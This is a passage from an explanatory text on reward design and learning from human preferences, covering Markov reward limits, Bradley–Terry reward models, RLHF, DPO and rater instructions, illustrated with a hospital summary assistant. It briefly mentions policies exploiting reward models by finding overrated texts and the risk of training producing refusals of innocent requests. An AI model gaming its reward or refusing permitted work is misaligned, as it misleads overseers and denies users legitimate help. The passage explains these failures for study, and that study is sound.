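| Brown twice | $b_1 + b_2$ | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to $a_1 + a_2 + b_1 + b_2$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with a total of 10 each. The two unacceptable totals must then also add up to 20. Since 10 is the best possible total, neither can exceed it, so both must be 10. All four policies tie, so maximizing reward doesn't favor policies that avoid sending a scan to the same doctor twice.

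Discounting the second reading doesn't help, because it multiplies $a_2$ and $b_2$ by the same factor. Abel and colleagues found that the problem remains whatever the discount factor is and however actions lead from one state to the other.

Either acceptable policy would be easy to reward by itself. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, note that a designer who wants one particular policy can give +1 for the action it prescribes and −1 for any other. The hospital could reward Adams for first readings and Brown for second ones, but it would lose the freedom to swap them. This method also requires the designer to know the right action in every state, which leaves the system little to learn.

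Whether the reward hypothesis holds depends partly on what it means to express a goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, regard the question as nearly trivial if a goal is just one desired policy. They use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and the reward must also distinguish between the imperfect policies that training does find.

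Abel and colleagues also measured how often reward cannot express a goal. For small environments, usually with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time and checked whether any reward made exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward. These cases became more common as the acceptable policies in a set became less alike.

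Their check is fast and produces a suitable reward whenever one exists. But it needs a complete description of a finite environment, and a hospital has no such description of its patients. They also proved that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

### Limits, fairness and priorities

Other goals fail because they combine several objectives in a way that no single reward can reproduce. Skalse and Abate proved that if any Markov reward gives the right ranking, a weighted sum of the separate objectives does too. This makes it fairly easy to find goals that fail, because it is enough to show that no weighted sum gives the right ranking.

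Reward can't always express a goal with a hard limit. Suppose brisk summaries score 1 for clarity and −1 for safety, while cautious ones score 0 for clarity and 1 for safety. The hospital wants as much clarity as possible, as long as average safety doesn't fall below 0. The best plan is to write half the summaries in each style, which gives 0.5 for clarity and exactly 0 for safety. If the hospital sets a reward of $b$ for a brisk summary and $c$ for a cautious one, this plan earns $(b + c)/2$ on average. That can't be higher than both $b$ and $c$, so no choice of rewards makes the mixed plan the only best one.

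The numbers come from Bowling and colleagues' example showing that hard limits break independence. The hospital prefers the half-and-half plan to writing only brisk summaries, because the all-brisk plan violates the limit. Suppose the hospital now flips a coin before each summary under either plan and writes a cautious one on tails. The all-brisk plan becomes half brisk, which is allowed and scores 0.5 for clarity. The half-and-half plan becomes a quarter brisk and scores 0.25. The hospital's preference has reversed, although both plans changed in the same way.

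Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. Its best policy may be to forage with a probability of one half, whereas a reward maximiser always has a best policy that involves no chance. They add that the problem comes from drives that work as limits. Having several drives isn't a problem in itself, because if food matters more to a hungry animal, the designer can include hunger in the state and make food more rewarding when the animal is hungry.

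Fairness can fail for a similar reason. Suppose the hospital judges an assistant by whichever group of patients it serves worst. Three assistants get these average clarity scores from native and non-native speakers:

| Assistant | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The hospital prefers Y, but no positive weighting of the two groups puts Y first. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted scores of X and Z add up to 12, so at least one of them scores 6 or more, while Y always scores 5.

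Strict priorities between values violate continuity instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives an example in which one outcome is infinitely bad, so any chance of it, however small, makes a plan worse than every safe plan. A hospital that says "never omit a dangerous finding, whatever the gain in clarity" is treating such an omission as infinitely bad.

A large penalty only approximates this rule. With a 1,000-point penalty, the assistant will still accept an extra risk of omission of up to 1 in 2,000 to gain half a point for clarity. Shakerinava and colleagues replace the single reward with a pair of numbers and compare pairs in dictionary order. Under this *lexicographic* goal, the plan with the higher chance of safety wins, and ordinary reward decides only between equally safe plans.

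But few hospitals would want the rule applied literally. An assistant that followed it would give up any amount of clarity for a one-in-a-billion improvement in safety, and would probably just copy out the original report. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic goals suit only objectives that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. A large penalty may therefore express what the hospital means better than the literal rule does.

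### Risk and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate illustrate risk aversion with a choice between a policy that reliably earns a reward of 5 and one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second policy averages 5.5, so a reward maximiser chooses it, though a cautious designer might prefer the certain 5.

For a single decision, the designer can fix this by scoring the large prize as 8 instead of 11, which lowers the gamble's average to 4. Over many steps, however, caution applies to the total reward, and the designer can set only the reward for each step. Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences the same way, their totals can differ only by a constant and a change of scale, provided the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it normally is in practice. A Markov reward therefore can't make large totals count for proportionately less, which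 the standard models of risk aversion require.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin flip that gives the agent 0 or 1, after which the agent chooses to take another 0 or 1. The designer scores a plan by its average total minus three times its variance, a measure of how much the total fluctuates. Always taking 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Taking the opposite of what the coin gave always makes the total 1, so it scores 1, but the agent has to remember the coin flip to do this.

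The same gap could matter to the hospital. One assistant might write 1 false summary in 100, at random. Another might write none in most months, but have a 1% chance each month of a fault that makes every summary false. Both write the same number of false summaries on average, so any score given to summaries one at a time rates the two assistants equally. If the hospital especially wants to avoid a month in which every summary is false, these scores can't express that preference.

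Skalse and Abate also identify *modal* goals, which concern what is possible rather than what happens. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back. In any one known environment, the designer can write an equivalent reward by working out from which states a return is possible. But no single reward works in every environment, and finding those states takes detailed knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

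A hospital might want patients always to be able to check an AI assistant's summary against the original report. Most patients will never try, so if the assistant stopped saying where to find the report, scores based on what patients do would hardly change.

Bowling and colleagues exclude a related kind of preference by assumption. In their framework, two policies that lead to the same histories are equally good, even if they would act differently in a state that neither ever reaches. If that state were a rare emergency, a hospital could reasonably prefer one policy over the other.

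### Adding memory, or using another language

Reward can express some of these goals if the state contains more information. To get second opinions from different doctors, the hospital can add the first reader's name to the state and give a reward of 1 whenever the second reader is someone else. In the coin example, recording how the coin landed is enough.

Recording everything gives the learner many more cases to distinguish, though. If a program makes 20 assignments in a row between two doctors, there are $2^{20}$ possible histories, just over a million, and a learner will see few of them twice. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. Recording only the relevant facts leaves far fewer cases, but someone has to know which facts are relevant.

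The assistant needs no extra memory within a single summary, because one score covers the whole text. But nothing connects different summaries unless the hospital scores them in batches. A single score for 100 summaries takes a lot of reading and gives the assistant little indication of which ones to change.

Extra memory doesn't help a reward express goals that break continuity, independence or completeness, because even a reward based on the full history requires all three. Strict priorities break continuity, limits on expected averages break independence, and values that the designer refuses to compare break completeness.

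For such cases a designer can use something other than reward. Abel and Ho compare Markov reward with other goal languages by what they can express and how convenient they are for computation. They list constrained, lexicographic and risk-sensitive goals as more expressive than Markov reward. Temporal logic is also more expressive, and lets a designer set conditions on the order of events, such as "reach the goal, but never before collecting the key". Markov reward is popular largely because algorithms can compute the value of a long plan one step at a time.

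A goal that reward can't express may still be learnable. Skalse and Abate point to existing training algorithms for strict priorities, hard limits, risk and some modal goals. They stated their conclusion more bluntly in the title of an earlier workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Their results also apply to systems that learn a reward from human preferences, since most methods for doing this assume that a single Markov reward fits the data.

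### A checklist for the medical summaries

The hospital can test its wishes with a few questions before it asks anyone for ratings.

- Can it compare any two summaries? Suppose one is clearer and the other more complete. If nobody is willing to say which is better, or that they are equally good, there is no score to give. A narrower question, such as which summary is better for a patient with no medical training, may produce an answer.

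- Does "never" really mean never? "Never omit a dangerous finding, whatever the gain in clarity" can't be part of a single score if the hospital means it literally. If it would accept some tiny risk, it can choose a large penalty and work out which trades that penalty allows. Otherwise it can keep the rule out of the reward and have a separate check block any summary that leaves out a dangerous finding, though the check will have to recognise such findings.

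- Is a limit about results or about expected rates? "At most ten faulty summaries this month" describes a history, so the hospital can express it by scoring the whole month. "An expected error rate of at most 1%" is a hard limit on an average, and needs a training method that handles the limit separately from the reward.

- Does the worth of one summary depend on the others? Treating patients alike does, and so does avoiding a month in which everything goes wrong. The hospital can score a batch by its worst-served group or by its total number of errors, at the price of fewer and less informative scores.

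- Is the wish about what patients could do? "Patients can always check the summary against the original" is hard to score from their behaviour. The hospital can instead reward something visible in the text, such as a link to the original report and a phone number for questions.

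## Replacing the reward signal with a model fitted to comparisons

The hospital needs people to score the assistant's summaries, and training takes a great many scores. If the assistant writes 200,000 practice summaries and a patient needs a minute to judge each one, patients will spend more than 3,300 hours on the task. The usual solution is to ask people for a few thousand judgements, fit a network to predict those judgements, and use the network to score everything else.

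### Recognising what nobody can write down

Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their examples of tasks for which a reward function is hard to write are cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The function would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula would often reward something other than a good scrambled egg. People could demonstrate the task for the robot to copy, but this is hard when the robot has many joints and a body very different from a human's. Someone watching the robot can still tell which of two attempts is better.

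The idea of fitting a model to people's feedback already existed. Lambert traces it to TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions and the agent learned from a model of those scores. TAMER handled much simpler tasks, whereas Christiano and colleagues wanted to train neural networks that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone would watch.

A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the method into a research programme. The programme separates learning what to achieve, which is done by the reward model, from learning how to achieve it, which is done by the policy. It assumes that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing one.

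They acknowledge a counterexample to the second assumption. If the task is to answer a yes-or-no question, judging the answer is as hard as answering. Asking for an explanation as well usually helps, because a judge can check the reasoning. In the hospital's task, patients can easily judge whether a summary is clear, but judging whether "the lump is harmless" is true takes a doctor and the original report.

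Leike and colleagues also suggest that some intentions have no precise definition, so learning them from people may be the only option. This goes further than the argument that reward is more convenient than a formula. "No more alarming than the finding warrants" could well be such an intention. Leike and colleagues deliberately left aside whose intentions the system should learn and how to weigh one person's against another's.

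### The 2017 experiments

The system ran three processes at once. A policy controlled a simulated robot or played a video game, at first more or less at random. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and clicked on the better clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A network called the reward predictor learned to predict these choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to increase the predicted reward. People kept judging clips of the policy's latest behaviour so that the predictor could adjust as the policy changed.

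Christiano and colleagues first tested this on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the system and used only to evaluate the results. They also blacked out each game's on-screen score and hid when a game ended, because either could have revealed the goal. The judges were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and took three to five seconds per pair.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on a reward model fitted to 700 human comparisons came close to training on the true reward. The evidence is a little thin because each task was run only once with human judges. The researchers also replaced the person with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the fitted model worked slightly better than the true reward. They think this is because the model also gives credit to behaviour that usually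 comes before a reward, so the policy gets feedback earlier.

Results were mixed across seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each. In the racing game Enduro, a policy that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it has little to learn from. The judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their comparisons beat the one that the same kind of algorithm learned from the game's score. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

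The best-known result is a backflip, a task for which no reward function existed. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat, from about 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot collected about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick:

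$r = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{effort} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$

The hand-written reward function rewards rotating backwards, and gives a larger reward if the robot is also high up, moving its joints with force and travelling backwards. It produces a backflip, but OpenAI calls it "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on comparisons. The test favoured human feedback, because the researchers did the judging themselves and knew exactly what they wanted to see.

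Human feedback was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. In *Learning through human feedback* (2017), Leike, Martic and Legg wrote that people had to review only around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour.

The timing of the comparisons affected what the policy learned. When the researchers collected all of them at the start, a policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. The predictor had overestimated the reward for situations that nobody had judged. A model fitted to comparisons is reliable only for behaviour close to what people have seen, and training moves the policy away from that behaviour.

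### From choices to scores

The procedure for a language model is much the same, except that a person compares whole texts. For the hospital it has four steps:

1. Take a medical report and have the assistant write two summaries of it.
2. Ask someone which summary is better, and record the choice.
3. After a few thousand such choices, fit a reward model that gives each summary a score and predicts the choices from the scores.
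4. Let the assistant write new summaries, score them with the reward model, and train the assistant to score higher.

Summarising was one of the first language tasks on which OpenAI tried this. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate examples. InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, used the same steps. According to Lambert, it used roughly 10,000 examples to teach the question-and-answer format, 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 for the final training.

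The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If summaries A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$

When two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

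Suppose the hospital has three summaries of the same report. When people compare A with B, 80% prefer A, and when they compare B with C, 70% prefer B. Turning the formula round gives the score gaps:

$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39 \qquad r_B - r_C = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.85$

If C has a score of 0, B has 0.85 and A has 2.23. Nobody has compared A with C, but the gap of 2.23 predicts that 90% of people would prefer A. A few thousand comparisons can replace millions because the model scores each new summary, and the scores predict how it would do against any other summary of the same report.

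A real reward model can't look up percentages, because most pairs of summaries appear only once. It is a language model whose last layer the engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, the loss is

$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$

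where $x$ is the report, $y_w$ is the summary that won the comparison, $y_l$ is the one that lost, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley–Terry formula again, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all comparisons. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice that the person made.

If 80 of 100 people choose A over B, a gap of 0 between the scores gives an average loss of 0.69. A gap of 1.39 lowers the loss to 0.50, but a gap of 3 raises it to 0.65, because the model then gives A a probability close to 1 even though 20 people chose B. The loss is therefore lowest when the gap matches how often people disagree.

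If all 100 people choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, even when the right choice is obvious. The predicted probability can then never exceed 95%, and an 80% majority corresponds to a gap of 1.61 instead of 1.39, so the scores depend on the assumption about mistakes as well as on the choices.

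### When the formula doesn't fit

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions that the Bradley–Terry model makes about people: their preferences don't run in circles, a single number for each option determines those preferences, only the difference between two options' numbers matters, and it makes no difference who is judging. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

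Suppose the hospital does compare A with C, and only 75% prefer A, not the predicted 90%. Perhaps people choose between A and B by clarity, but start to think about completeness when they see C. No set of three scores can now reproduce all three percentages. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training in such cases finds the scores whose predictions come closest overall to the real choice frequencies, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

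| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Best-fitting prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 80% | 73% |
| B with C | 70% | 63% |
| A with C | 75% | 82% |

When each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gets every percentage wrong by about seven points but still ranks the three summaries correctly. If the hospital had collected mostly comparisons of A with C, the fit would have been close for that pair and worse for the other two, so the scores depend partly on which pairs someone chose to show.

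A more worrying problem is that, even when the formula fits perfectly, a score gap reflects how reliably people prefer one summary to another, not how much better it is. Suppose 98% of patients prefer a summary without a glaring spelling mistake to one with it, and 60% prefer a summary that mentions the follow-up scan to one that doesn't. The score gaps are 3.89 and 0.41, so an assistant trained on these scores would leave out mentions of nine follow-up scans to avoid one spelling mistake.

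Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure how much one outcome matters compared with another because they come from gambles that a person considers break-even. Bradley–Terry scores come from how often people disagree or have lapses of attention when comparing outcomes, so treating them as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities requires the extra assumption that people disagree less when more is at stake.

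### What the choices leave open

The comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores. If A, B and C score 2.23, 0.85 and 0, adding 100 to each score doesn't change the gaps between them, so the predictions stay the same. The designer could even add a different constant to the scores for each report, because people only compare summaries of the same report.

This is harmless when the assistant has to choose between summaries of the same report. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions which differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same best policy. But if the hospital automatically sent out any summary that scored above 5 and passed the rest to a doctor, the threshold would have no clear meaning, since a 6 for one report and a 4 for another may differ only in the arbitrary constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading the raw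 score as an absolute utility. It recommends checking how well the model predicts unseen comparisons, whether its predicted probabilities are accurate, and how systems trained on it behave.

Reward functions that fit the same data can differ in more than their constants. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this ambiguity in general and ask which reward functions would remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result.

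The thermostat from the introduction provides a harmless case. Suppose we add to its reward, at every step, $\gamma$ times how close the room now is to 70°F, minus how close it was a step earlier. Over a long run, these additions cancel out except for an amount that depends only on the starting temperature. They therefore don't change which policy is best or how someone would rank two runs from the same starting point by total reward.

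For a harmful case, suppose that everyone asked prefers A to B and B to C. Scores of 30, 20 and 0 predict this almost perfectly, and so do scores of 30, 10 and 0. The assistant has to choose between a safe style that always produces a summary as good as B and a risky one that produces a summary as good as A half the time and as good as C otherwise. The risky style averages 15 under both sets of scores. The safe style gets 20 under the first set and 10 under the second, so the assistant's choice depends on B's score, which the comparisons don't determine.

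Some ambiguity comes from having the wrong pairs rather than too few. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a recorded choice doesn't include the reason for it. If the summaries that mention the follow-up scan are also friendlier, a model that rewards friendliness fits the data as well as one that rewards mentioning the scan. The hospital could separate the two by including curt summaries that mention the scan, but it would have to suspect the confusion first. Pukdee and colleagues also show that learning depends on how well the comparisons connect the outputs. If people compare plain summaries only with plain ones and technical summaries only with technical ones, their choices don't show which kind is better.

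### Has the utility function come back?

The case for reward signals began with the difficulty of writing a utility function. But the model the hospital has fitted is, in form, a utility function over texts. It gives a number to any summary of any report, and an algorithm trains the assistant to make that number as high as possible.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the last step of a reward model as a weighted sum of features that the language model has extracted from the text. The hospital's first formula was also a weighted sum, but it had three named features, while a model the size of GPT-3 has 12,288 unnamed ones. The backflip example shows the same difference on a smaller scale. Anyone can read the handwritten function and see that it rewards height, but the fitted predictor for the robot tasks had two layers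 of 64 units, and none of the 4,096 connections between those layers has a label.

So the hospital avoids the two difficulties that Everitt and Hutter found with utility functions. Nobody has to write the function, and because the reward model takes in ordinary text, nobody has to translate it into the system's internal picture of the world. But nobody can check the reward model by reading it. Leike and colleagues say an advantage of separate reward models is that "if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for". The hospital gets this advantage only if it can understand its reward model some other way.

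The hospital can still test a function it can't read. It could delete "not" from "The lump is not cancer" in a good summary and see whether the score drops. The same change hardly lowered the readability formula's score. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, suggest a similar search for texts with unexpectedly high or low scores. They complain that companies rarely let outsiders do this. Anyone can try to trick a public chatbot, but companies usually keep the reward model behind it private.

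The reward model also scores only the text, while the hospital's original formula was about whether the patient ends up with a clear and complete picture. A summary gets the same score whether the patient understands it, misreads it or never opens it. The model predicts which of two texts people would pick, and the hospital has to assume that these choices correlate with what patients later understand.

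### Keeping the score without the model

If the policy's only use for the reward model is to learn from its scores, one might ask whether it could learn from the comparisons directly. Rafailov and colleagues showed that it can, with a method called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Their derivation starts from the usual aim of the final training step:

$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$

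Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the assistant before this step, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from it. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving, which keeps the assistant near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. This problem has an exact solution:

$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$

Under the best policy, the probability of each text is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the text's score, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the old assistant could write only A, B and C, with a probability of one third each, and $\beta$ is 1. If their scores are 2.23, 0.85 and 0, the factors are 9.33, 2.33 and 1, and the new probabilities are 74%, 18% and 8%.

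The trick is to read the equation backwards. If the scores determine the best policy, the policy also reveals the scores:

$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$

In the example, the logarithms of new over old probability are 0.79, −0.59 and −1.44, and before rounding the gaps between them are again 1.39 and 0.85. Nobody could calculate $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since it involves every possible text. But it depends only on the report, so it is one of those constants that the comparisons can't detect, and it drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is the first term, the implied score $s(x,y)$, which takes only the old and new probabilities to calculate. Putting it into the loss gives

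$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l)\big)\right]$

Training raises the probability of the winning summary relative to the losing one, and it makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It matched or beat ordinary RLHF at summarising and at single-turn dialogue. Lambert recalls that the method had little influence for several months, until researchers found that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step. DPO then became the standard choice for openly published models. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning has still continued to prevail, even though it needs far more infrastructure.

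DPO keeps the implied utility function. Under mild assumptions, every reward function that Bradley–Terry allows can take this form, up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO also keeps all the assumptions about people. But it removes the separation between "what" and "how". If the assistant writes a bad summary, a hospital with a separate reward model can look up the summary's score. A high score means the goal is wrong, and a low one means the assistant hasn't learned to meet it. After DPO, a summary has a high implied score exactly when training has made it more likely, so the hospital can't use the score as a separate check on what the assistant has learned.

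### The reward channel and the reward model compared

Lambert and colleagues argue that researchers adopted control theory's methods for RLHF without checking whether the assumptions still held. Control theory deals with physical systems such as circuits and robots, with goals such as minimizing energy use. Rewards there are "stable and determinative", meaning that the same action in the same situation always earns the same number, and that number determines how good the action was. RLHF's equations use a reward model in place of such a reward, even though the two differ in kind.

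| | Reward channel | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the number | A rule or judge that evaluates each result | A network fitted to a sample of past judgements |
| Status of the number | It defines the task | It estimates what people would choose |
| Zero point and scale | The designer sets both | Zero is arbitrary for each prompt, and the scale depends on how often people agree |
| Best possible result | Often known, such as a won game | Unknown |
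| Whose goal it is | One designer or judge | A mixture of everyone who took part |
| Changes during training | Usually none | The designer can collect more comparisons and refit |
| Main way to cheat | Tampering with the sensor | Finding texts that the network overrates |

The reward model does have one clear advantage: a planning agent can consult it before acting, as the repair by Everitt and colleagues requires.

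People's preferences drift over time, and Lambert and colleagues point out that they can shift even while someone works through a long series of pairs. The fitted network, however, gives a summary the same score this year and next. In the equations it therefore looks just like the stable reward of control theory, although it records only what some people chose on certain days. If patients get used to AI summaries and start to want more detail, the score won't change until the hospital collects new comparisons.

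Unlike a rule that defines the task, a network can also be wrong about the people it was fitted to. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models agree with human choices about 60 to 75% of the time. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because people disagree with each other. In the three-summary example, a model that always picked the favourite in each pair would agree with individual people 80%, 70% and 75% of the time, or 75% on average if each pair came up equally often. The hospital can't tell from the agreement rate alone how much of the remaining shortfall comes from the network's errors. Some choices also have no right answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert asks readers to choose between two AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish, and their choices can be checked only against other people's.

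The fitting step treats each choice as evidence about what people want, allowing for mistakes and leaving room for doubt. This is close to what De Font-Reaulx calls the evidential reading of reward. The hospital then gives the score to an algorithm that maximises it as if it were the goal, which is the constitutive reading. The ordinary version of the method doesn't pass the doubt on to that algorithm. A summary that scores 8 because hundreds of patients liked similar ones gets the same reward as one that scores 8 because the network was never trained on anything like it. Christiano and colleagues could partly measure this difference because they fitted several predictors and could see where they disagreed. They used the disagreement to decide which clips to show people next, but trained the policy on the predictors' average.

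## Choosing who judges and what they are told

In the second step of its procedure, the hospital asks someone which of two summaries is better. It has to decide who judges and what "better" means, and both decisions affect every score the reward model gives.

### What raters are told

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reprints more than 700 words of the instructions given to InstructGPT's raters. Raters had to judge whether each output was helpful, truthful and harmless, and the instructions defined each word and gave examples. A helpful answer uses clear language, doesn't ramble and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. A truthful summary adds no details that aren't in the original.

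These criteria can conflict, so the instructions include rules for trading them off. Truth and harmlessness normally come first. A rater can prefer a less truthful output only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject. Medical advice counts as high-stakes, so a clearer summary of a scan shouldn't beat a more accurate one. If two outputs are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters must rank the one more likely to harm the user lower, or mark a tie if they can't tell.

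These instructions look a lot like the utility function that the hospital gave up on. That function assigned weights to "clear", "complete" and "alarming", while the instructions give rules for prioritizing "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless". But people read the instructions, so nobody has to define clear language by counting syllables.

While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluations they told them to put truth and harmlessness first. Raters therefore judged the finished system by different priorities from those the reward model had learned. Training the model to put truth and harmlessness first might have made it refuse innocent requests.

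The rule about ties also affects the scores. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged raters to mark ties, then left the ties out when fitting the reward model. Raters for *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual language model, had to use tie labels sparingly. In a human audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters could choose a tie or "both bad" whenever either applied. They had to judge correctness first, and could consider length, fluency and politeness only if the answers were otherwise tied.

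Suppose 100 people compare summaries A and B. Thirty prefer A, ten prefer B, and sixty see no difference. If the hospital drops the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining choices, which gives it a Bradley–Terry lead of 1.10. If the hospital makes everyone choose and the undecided split evenly, A wins 60% and its lead falls to 0.41. If the undecided instead all choose B because it is friendlier, B wins 70 to 30.

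### Extension, evidence or authority

A rater might think an output is harmless but suspect that the company would disagree. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that which view the rater should report depends on what the rater's judgement is for, and distinguishes three accounts of that purpose.

On the *extension* account, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. A good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with.

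On the *evidence* account, raters know something the designers don't, so it would be irrational to ignore them. They may know a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or show what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive.

On the *authority* account, raters have a right to decide because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose decision gives the designers a reason to act on it even if they think it is mistaken.

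Each account calls for a different way of collecting judgements:

| | Extension | Evidence about a fact | Evidence about preferences | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant expertise | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | A random or representative group |
| Typical question | Which output fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
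| How to check raters | Compare them with the designers' own answers | See whether they agree with each other | Neither check is suitable | Neither check is suitable |
| What to record | Usually the winner | Usually the winner | The share on each side | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Take the report of a 6 mm nodule that is probably benign. Version P tells the patient that the lump is very probably harmless and that they should come back in six months. Version Q adds, "There is a small chance that it is cancer." Suppose the hospital asks 100 people to choose between them and 60 pick P.

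If the raters are meant to apply the hospital's view, the 60 who chose P may be wrong. For example, the medical board might want every summary to mention cancer when the report doesn't rule it out. The hospital should ask raters which version fits that policy, and test them on pairs the board has already judged. A majority for P would mean the hospital had explained its policy badly or picked the wrong raters, and the board could record Q as the winner.

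If the raters are evidence about a fact, they need a question with a right answer. "Which version is better?" may not have one, but "Which version describes the risk correctly?" does, and the hospital should put it to radiologists. It can then treat disagreement as error and go with the majority. If each of 101 radiologists is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. (This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and it fails if the radiologists share a mistake.)

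If the hospital wants to know what patients prefer, it should ask a representative sample and treat the 60–40 split as the result. Recording only that P won would discard the other 40 patients' answers. It would also change the scores, because a 60% share gives P a lead of 0.41, while fitting to a single recorded win pushes the lead as high as the procedure allows.

If patients have authority over the matter, the hospital should ask a randomly chosen panel of them whether its summaries should mention small risks of cancer, and commit in advance to accepting the answer. It can't then remove panel members who disagree with the board. Under majority rule, leaving out the risks wins, but patients who want to know about them may still have a claim that the hospital should respect.

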